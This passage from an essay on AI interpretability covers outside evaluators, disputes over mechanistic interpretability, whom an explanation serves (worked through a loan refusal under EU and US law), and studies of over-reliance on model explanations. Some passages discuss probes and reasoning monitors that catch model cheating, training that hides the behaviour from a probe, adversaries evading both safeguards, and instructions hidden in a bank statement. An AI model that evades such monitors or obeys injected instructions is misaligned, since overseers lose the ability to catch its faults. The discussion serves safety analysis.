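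Outside investigators could make such evidence more credible. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will analyse the insides of models to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment, according to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Its findings will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

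Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help with interpretability but thinks this looks a lot like contract work. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, OpenAI's leaders had already spoken to Goodfire several times over the summer, while their staff were trying to understand the security breaches its AI had caused. Anthropic is one of Goodfire's investors. These ties don't make Goodfire's findings wrong, but helping a developer debug its models is not the same as checking that developer independently.

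The wider programme has drawn stronger criticism. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who now runs the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow access and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. She thinks conversations with employees help investigators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

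Amodei warns against training models directly on interpretability results. His warning also applies to probes, because training a model to lower a probe's score can change how the model represents a behaviour without removing the behaviour. Pausing the training run or fixing a faulty task when the probe detects the behaviour carries less of this risk.

### Amodei, Nanda and their critics

People who agree on most of these results still disagree about what to expect from the field. Amodei hopes for something like a brain scan that would reveal even problems nobody suspected. The auditing games have come closest so far to testing that hope. They show that internal tools can help uncover an unknown fault, but researchers had planted the faults, and simpler tools often did as well or better.

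Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think that much of this effort is a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that a decade of work and a great deal of money have produced few practical results, and they cite DeepMind's recent disappointment with autoencoders. Their main objection is that, like Lillicrap and Kording, they doubt a large network has an explanation short enough for a person to follow. They compare the search for one to predicting the weather from individual molecules. They recommend studying large-scale patterns first and moving to finer detail only where necessary.

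This is a good argument against making safety depend on complete explanations, but a weaker one against looking inside models at all. *Representation engineering*, the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer and that Hendrycks helped develop, also reads and changes patterns of activations. Probes and steering belong to that approach as much as to mechanistic interpretability, so their successes support both sides. Shone and Dunlap's work on unlearning is harder to reconcile with the critics' view, because it examined individual neurons and explained why a method of control that had seemed to work was failing.

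Nanda's view falls between the two. He once hoped that researchers would fully reverse-engineer models, but now expects interpretability to be one useful tool among several. He told Wiblin that being able to detect deceptive AI with only medium reliability would be "incredibly helpful", and that no method will solve the whole problem. He therefore recommends that developers combine imperfect safeguards, so that one catches what another misses.

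How well two safeguards work together depends on whether they miss the same actions. Suppose a probe and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning text each miss 20 per cent of dangerous actions. Only 4 per cent get past both if their failures are independent, but 20 per cent do if they miss the same actions. Goodfire reported that its probes caught cheating that text monitors had missed, which is evidence that their failures don't fully overlap. An adversary looking for actions that escape both would increase the overlap.

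Anthropic's interpretability team has moved closer to Nanda's view by turning to present-day safety work. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team now gives more weight to research that could help immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As monitoring reasoning text becomes less effective, developers will need safeguards that examine the model's internals to catch more problems.

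## What counts as interpretable, and to whom?

A probe that detects cheating is useful to a developer deciding whether to pause a training run, but not to someone who wants to know why a model refused them a loan. Tomsett and colleagues, in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), take up the idea that people should ask to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is interpretable.

They distinguish six roles. At the invented lender, *creators* build the model, an *operator* enters the applications and an *executor* uses the scores to decide on them. The *decision-subject* is the applicant, the *data-subjects* are the earlier borrowers whose records trained the model, and an *examiner* audits it. A loan officer who enters an application and then decides on it is both operator and executor. In another 2018 paper, *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Alun Preece and colleagues divide people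 into developers, theorists, ethicists and users. They suggest that researchers can't agree on what "interpretable" means because these groups want different things.

A role is only a rough guide to what someone needs. Suresh and colleagues, in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), point out that an auditor may want to examine individual decisions as closely as a developer does, without having a developer's training. They prefer to describe people's knowledge separately from their goals. For example, a loan officer may know a lot about local employers and nothing about neural networks, while the applicant may be a data scientist.

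Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, studied companies where some people build models, others try to break them and others use the results. What counted as interpretable depended on a person's role, and the groups negotiated it among themselves. The "breakers" often know the subject better than they know machine learning, like the doctors who recognised the reason for the asthma rule.

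Whether a model is interpretable therefore depends on who is trying to understand it and why. An engineer looking for a reversed effect can find it in the sixteen numbers of the lender's small network. Most applicants would learn nothing from those numbers, but an applicant can still understand the network well enough to decide whether to pay off some debt.

### Refused rather than what?

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Tim Miller, who reviewed the research on this in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), calls the alternative a *foil*. Their full question is "Why this rather than that?", and the answer depends on the foil.

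The network scored the applicant whose accounts are six years old on average, with a debt ratio of 0.5 and one late payment, at −0.15, and the lender refused the application. There are two correct explanations for the refusal, depending on the comparison. The same application without the late payment would have scored 0.32, so in that comparison the reason is the late payment. The reason is the age of the accounts when the comparison is with a neighbour who has the same debt and the same late payment but scored 0.22, because the neighbour's accounts are a year older.

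Contrastive questions are often easier to answer than open ones because, as *Explainable AI* (2017) explains, the answer has to cover only the difference between two cases. Someone can give it without knowing everything that caused either one. The lender can answer both the applicant's questions by running the network again, even if nobody there knows what any neuron represents.

Miller also found that people rarely expect a complete explanation and want a selection of causes suited to what they already know. A complete account of the refusal would include all sixteen numbers and the training data behind them. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) compares six ways of explaining a refused loan, from naming a few key features to listing every relevant factor.

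Whoever chooses which reasons to give has some power over the person who receives them. The applicant can't undo a genuine late payment but can reduce the debt, or wait about five months for the accounts to get older, so a helpful lender would mention the debt and the age of the accounts. A lender that didn't want to discuss how it treats debt could truthfully mention only the late payment.

Mittelstadt and colleagues cite the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks older theories can deal with those that are. Even if he is right, contrastive explanations still have a practical advantage, because explaining one decision is easier than explaining a whole model.

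### One refusal, five explanations

Five people might ask about this refusal, each for a different purpose:

| Reader | Question | Explanation that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | What can I change, and can I appeal? | "We used the age of your accounts (six years), your debt (50 per cent of your available credit) and one late payment. We would have approved the loan if your debt had been 47 per cent, or if you had made no late payment. If our records are wrong, you can have them corrected. You can also ask for a person to review the decision." |
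| Loan officer | Should I override the model? | "The estimated chance of repayment is 46 per cent, just below the limit of 50. Without the late payment it would have been 58. The model doesn't know why the payment was late." |
| Developer | What is broken? | "A late payment lowers this score by 0.47, but it raises the score of an applicant with new accounts and high debt by 0.13, because neuron 1 is at zero for that applicant." |
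| Regulator | Is the rule lawful? | "The model refuses 60 per cent of applicants who recently came from abroad and 30 per cent of others. Most of the gap comes from the age of their accounts. Without that input, the model would be slightly less accurate." |
| Safety researcher | What else might the model do? | "The model would approve someone with twenty-year-old accounts, no debt and ten late payments. The training data contained nobody like that." |

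The regulator's percentages and the remark about the training data are made up for the example. The other figures follow from the network's weights. For applications close to this one, the score is 2.95 − 6.2 × debt, which reaches zero at a debt ratio of about 0.476. The chances of repayment are based on the assumption that the lender converts the network's scores the same way as its old formula's scores.

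A loan applicant may learn from a refusal letter that they would have qualified with slightly less debt, but that doesn't help the loan officer judge whether the refusal was a mistake. The officer needs to know how close the decision was and what the model left out. For example, if the applicant missed a payment while in hospital, the officer may have a good reason to override the refusal.

The letter would mislead a developer. The late payment did count against this applicant, so a developer who read only this letter would assume that the network treats late payments sensibly. Reading all the lender's letters wouldn't reveal the fault either. The applicant with two-year-old accounts would have scored even lower without a late payment, so the lender would never say that having no late payment could have led to approval.

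The developer's explanation could also mislead applicants. Someone with new accounts might conclude that missing a payment would help their application, but it would raise their score by only 0.13, which would still be too low for approval, and damage their record with other lenders.

A regulator could read a thousand of a lender's refusal letters, find each one reasonable and still not notice that the lender refuses newcomers twice as often as other applicants. The refusal rates don't explain why the lender refused a particular newcomer, but they could support that person's complaint of discrimination. The same applicant may therefore need both the letter and the regulator's figures.

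The explanation a regulator needs from a lender also depends on the law, and can change even when the model doesn't. On 22 April 2026 the American Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, by the law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings, reports that under the rule the Act doesn't make lenders liable for disparate impact, meaning a practice that hits one group harder without anyone intending it. Previously, unequal refusal rates could support a claim if the lender had no adequate business reason for the practice or could have used a less discriminatory one. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that a claim will now require proof of intentional discrimination. For such a claim, an American regulator would have to find out why the lender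 chose to use the age of accounts.

The safety researcher's finding is about someone who may never apply, a person with twenty years of history and ten late payments. The lender's old formula would have given this person a score of −3. The network gives 0.6, because the long history cancels out the late payments in neuron 1 and the other two neurons are at zero. An explanation of an actual refusal would not have revealed this. If the lender replaced the network with an agent built on a language model, the researcher would have many more questions like this, such as whether instructions hidden in a bank statement could get a loan approved.

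### Ten euros a month

Under Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may make a purely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects only in certain cases, such as when a contract requires it or the applicant has agreed. In those two cases, the applicant can give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

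A lender can't always avoid these rules by buying its scores from someone else. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The EU's highest court held that an automated credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what "meaningful information" is in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). The case began when an Austrian phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, sent her information that made her credit look very good and told her it had given certain facts about her equal weight. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should receive much more, including Dun & Bradstreet's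 formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

The Court of Justice instead gave her a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a short and intelligible form. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step meets this standard by itself. But a company can't refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that the calculation is too complex. The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, telling the woman how far different data would have changed the result. If the real assessment differed from the favourable one she had received, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain the difference.

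The words "actually applied" rule out a post-hoc rationalisation, but they don't require a company to describe the mechanism. "We would have approved the loan if your debt had been 47 per cent" could be enough if it is true, even if nobody at the lender knows what a particular neuron in the model does. This fits the judges' main purpose, which was to let people contest decisions. An applicant can't easily check whether such a statement is true, but a data protection authority can, because the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs.

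In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, calls for fuller explanations that help people recognise when a company has broken the law, for instance by using biased data or leaving out human oversight. To recognise such breaches, an applicant would need some of the information that the table assigns to the regulator and the developer.

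### The AI Act's moving dates

The EU's AI Act adds rules for high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, including credit scoring. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed many of these rules. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected.

| Article | Who benefits | What they must get | Applies to credit scoring from |
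|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The company using the system | Enough transparency to interpret the output and use it properly, with instructions that cover accuracy and known risks | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | The person overseeing it | The means to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | The person affected | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |

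The amendment didn't mention Article 86. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that provisions the amendment didn't address keep their original dates, which for Article 86 was 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the section that classifies systems as high-risk won't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. A credit applicant who relied on Article 86 today might therefore find that it didn't yet cover the scoring system.

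Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Its main use will probably be in cases that the GDPR may not cover, such as when a loan officer considers a score before making a real decision. The Act will apply to most systems already in use in December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that introduced its network before that date and did not significantly change the design could avoid these duties.

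None of the three articles requires a faithful account of the mechanism. Articles 13 and 14 come closest to the loan officer's needs, because they are about using and overriding a system's output. Article 14 also requires that the overseer be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The instructions for use need to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a system without that ability isn't automatically illegal.

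### Principal reasons in America

American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. A 2023 CFPB circular quotes the standard that the principal reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". According to the circular, notices giving these reasons are meant to expose discrimination, let people correct mistakes and help them improve their credit. The agency's *Innovation spotlight* page states that lenders may not use technology that leaves them unable to give accurate reasons.

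That page is now in the CFPB's archive. The agency also withdrew the 2023 circular and an earlier one about complex algorithms on 12 May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. The duty to give reasons still applies, because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, and the circulars only interpreted it. The April 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B.

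An accurate reason can contain very little information. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. It also accepts more than one way of picking the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Under the lender's old, readable formula, our applicant scored −0.1. Suppose the averages are as follows:

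| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of accounts | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Debt | −1.5 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| Late payments | −0.8 | −0.16 | −0.4 |

The applicant is behind people who barely passed only on late payments, by 0.64. Compared with everyone, the applicant is furthest behind on the age of the accounts, by 0.8, and late payments matter least. A notice based on either comparison would be accurate, but the first would suggest paying bills on time and the second would suggest waiting. Even when the formula is perfectly readable, the main reason depends on which comparison someone chooses.

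A lender using an opaque model may also misidentify the factors behind a decision. JD Supra's *CFS Bites of the Month* reports that CFPB examiners found car lenders using credit models with more than a thousand inputs without having checked that their methods for selecting reasons produced accurate results. Explanation tools often disagree about which inputs mattered most, so a lender that copies the top few from one tool can't be confident that its notices meet the standard. American law requires lenders to report accurately which factors counted, but not to explain how the model combined them.

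### Trade secrets and higher credit limits

Companies often object, with some reason, that explanations give away trade secrets. The boundary between approval and refusal under the lender's old formula is a flat plane, and three points determine a plane. If three refused applicants with sufficiently different files learned the exact debt at which the lender would have approved them, they or a competitor could compare the letters and work out the whole approval rule. A similar method would work on the small network, but it would take more letters.

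Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business secret. In its 2025 ruling, the Court of Justice rejected such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. This is sensible because the applicant mostly needs a short explanation, and someone else can compare it with the model.

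Gaming is a harder problem. Suppose our applicant owes $5,000 and has a credit limit of $10,000. After reading that a debt ratio of 47 per cent would have been enough, the applicant could either pay off $300 or persuade the bank to raise the limit to $10,700. Raising the limit would bring the ratio to just under 47 per cent and the network would approve the loan, although the applicant would owe as much as before and probably be no more likely to repay.

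The more precisely an explanation describes the model, the easier the model is to game. Secrecy would make gaming harder, but it would also stop honest applicants from learning what to improve, which American notices are partly meant to tell them. A better answer is to choose inputs that people can't easily change without also becoming better borrowers, such as the amount owed relative to income, with the income checked by the lender. If a model is safe from gaming only while nobody knows how it works, the lender has a reason to improve it as well as a reason to keep it secret.

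### Choosing an easy audience

If interpretability depends on the audience, a developer could pick one that is easy to please. The developer could show loan officers a neat chart, ask whether they found it clear, and advertise the model as interpretable. Lipton's warning about explanations tuned to satisfy people applies here.

The objection works against definitions that mention only the audience. If the definition also includes the purpose, satisfying the officers isn't enough. They must also be able to use the explanation, for example to override the right decisions. Someone other than the developer can test this. An applicant's letter is even easier to test, by changing the debt to 47 per cent and running the model again to see whether it approves the loan. Whether an explanation is true doesn't depend on the reader, although its level of detail can.

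A developer can still choose whose questions to answer. It may explain single refusals well and never look for the applicant with ten late payments. The law prevents some of this by naming people whom companies must satisfy, mainly applicants and the staff who oversee a system. Safety researchers have no comparable right of their own, but the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to order access to certain systems built on general-purpose models, demand explanations of them and appoint independent experts. For other systems, buyers and regulators can at least insist that developers who claim interpretability say to whom and for what purpose, such as "interpretable to loan officers who are deciding whether to override a refusal", so that someone can check the claim.

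## Do explanations help people judge when to trust a model?

A loan officer who reads that a model recommended refusing an applicant because of a late payment still has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. A good explanation should make the officer more likely to accept the model's recommendation when it is right and less likely to when it is wrong. Researchers call this *appropriate reliance*, and accepting wrong recommendations *over-reliance*. Testing for appropriate reliance is stricter than asking whether people find an explanation clear or say they trust the model. It is closer to testing for warranted trust, because the officer's reliance has to depend on how good the recommendations are.

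### More trust, worse decisions

Suppose the invented lender's model recommends approving or refusing each of 100 loans, and 70 of its recommendations are right. An officer who overrides a recommendation does the opposite, so overriding a wrong one leads to the right decision.

| | Right ones accepted (of 70) | Wrong ones accepted (of 30) | Total accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
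| No explanation | 60 | 12 | 72 | 78 |
| Persuasive explanation | 64 | 22 | 86 | 72 |
| Informative explanation | 64 | 6 | 70 | 88 |

With the persuasive explanations, officers accept 14 more recommendations than before but make six fewer right decisions. They make ten more right decisions with the informative explanations, while accepting slightly fewer recommendations. A lender that measured only how often its officers agreed with the model would choose the persuasive explanations and get worse decisions.

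Persuasion can also look like a success if the model is much more accurate than the people using it, because almost any increase in agreement then improves their decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this problem in earlier studies that seemed to favour explanations. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with a model's predictions and explanations. But the model alone was right 87 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it.

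### Apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a model is safer to use when people can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some people saw its weights, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference between the groups' answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

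People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow it any more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct these mistakes.

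The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layouts. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants that these apartments were unusual, and the difference between visible and hidden weights almost disappeared.

This is consistent with the pneumonia project, in which readable rules revealed the problem with asthma. The researchers and doctors in that project examined the model itself for faults. The people pricing apartments had to notice when a generally sensible model was wrong about one apartment, and knowing the model's weights doesn't help much with that if they overlook the second bathroom.

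Experts looking for faults don't always find them either. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age in the charts. Some participants used SHAP, and others used a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input, like the later pneumonia model. On average they found 2.5 of the six problems, and only four people noticed the age problem. One wrote of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

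The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had paid some attention to the charts, but they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. People read the charts of the readable model more accurately than those from SHAP, which is a point in favour of readable models, though neither tool prevented over-reliance.

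### Clinicians and a biased model

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help when a person and a model are about equally accurate and could correct each other's mistakes. They had 1,626 people either judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or answer questions from a law school admission test. The explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and written arguments for the test questions. People working with the model were more accurate than either people or the model alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing only the model's confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

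In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. They saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

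| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0 per cent without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost with the biased model, and that difference could be due to chance. The upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the benefit is 7.2 points, but even a gain that large would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI.

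The heatmaps may have been accurate. According to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model tended to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. To catch the bias, a clinician would have had to recognise the highlighted area as bone, work out that the model was using it to estimate age, and then discount the prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar lack of benefit among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent, and adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain.

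*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. It mattered more whether the people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. In one set of experiments, people alone identified 81 per cent of birds correctly, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

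### Reading a language model's reasons

Most of these earlier explanations were charts, weights or highlighted regions, but explanations from a language model are in ordinary sentences, which people can read without training. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared answers. They relied more on an answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but this result is less certain because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, and the researchers hadn't planted the contradictions.

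Seeing a model's reasoning can also lead people to neglect what they know. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to decide whether to hire job candidates. A language model recommended a decision based on education and experience. In half the rounds, participants also saw a rating of the candidate's personality, which was the best single guide to the right answer, and were told that the model didn't have it. In these rounds, people agreed with the model 77.3 per cent of the time if they saw only its recommendation, and more than 81 per cent if they also saw its reasoning. Knowing the personality rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 points without the reasoning, but by only 15 points with the longest version of it. These effects are small, but the reasoning led people to make less use of their own information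 when they had good reason to rely on it.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. High school graduates, 25 in each group, judged a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
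|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. But in their data, people who read the full reasoning text accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their judgements were as accurate overall as those of people who saw arguments on both sides. Of the explanations, only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

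People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful 83 per cent of the time for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the reasoning text. But a different model had written the argument afterwards, so it could not have been a report of how the first model reached its answer.

The most encouraging recent result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw its standard answer, which had little or no explanation. They followed wrong diagnoses about 30 per cent of the time, whereas radiologists who saw a ranked list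 of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first choice at least 63 per cent of the time.

Some of this advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its steps and in 75 per cent when it gave the standard answer. Among cases where it was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, so they would have done better on the study's cases by agreeing with it more often.

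### Why reasons persuade

People may over-rely on a model because they take fluent reasons as a sign of competence. The hiring experiment supports this, because a short version of the reasoning raised agreement about as much as a version with three separate arguments. If people had been weighing the arguments, the amount of reasoning would probably have mattered. People may also supply missing reasons themselves. In *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (MIT Technology Review, 2020), Harmanpreet Kaur said participants surprised the researchers by making up stories to account for odd patterns in the data.

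Overload better explains the apartment results, since a short note about the unusual layouts removed most of the harm. It fits the hiring experiment less well, because the longer reasoning did not lead to significantly more agreement than the short version.

Checking an explanation also takes effort, and people may reasonably decide it isn't worth it. Making them commit to their own answer first might help. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected its mistakes better if they had already made their own estimate. But participants in the hiring experiment also decided first, and the model's reasoning still swayed them. Thinking about a case beforehand may help people notice an apartment's odd layout without helping them judge whether an argument is sound.

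### Answers that are cheap to check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the experiments with Bansal, argue that the results are mixed because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023). In their maze example, a person told only that there is a way through has to trust the model or solve the maze. If the model also highlights a path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

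Suppose solving a maze takes two minutes, checking a path takes ten seconds, and 80 per cent of the model's paths are valid. Someone who checks every path and solves only the mazes where the path is invalid needs 10 + 0.2 × 120 = 34 seconds per maze on average, and never has to trust the model. This works even if the model is worse at mazes than the person.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people check the model's answer. In all five where it did, people working with the model did better than either the model alone or people alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people working with the model also did better without explanations.

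This pattern is striking, but it rests on only five successes, and Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations counted as checkable. They classed the written arguments about law school questions as uncheckable, although a careful reader could check some of the logic. The experiment by Kim and colleagues is useful independent evidence. When answers came with links to sources, people relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones. A link lets people check an answer without depending on the model's own argument.

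On this account, an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A reader can confirm that 36 plus 59 is 95 by following the schoolbook method of carrying the one, even though Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't add the numbers that way. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to find a fault in the model or predict what it will do with other inputs. Fok and Weld limit their argument to people deciding whether to accept a single answer.

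For many important decisions, no explanation lets people check the model's answer. A loan officer can check that an applicant missed a payment, but cannot confirm today that the applicant would fail to repay. Experience could still teach people when the model tends to be wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

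When people got explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both, the combination did 0.30 standard deviations better, though the estimate is uncertain and the true effect could be zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

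Feedback would also be hard to provide in lending. An officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.
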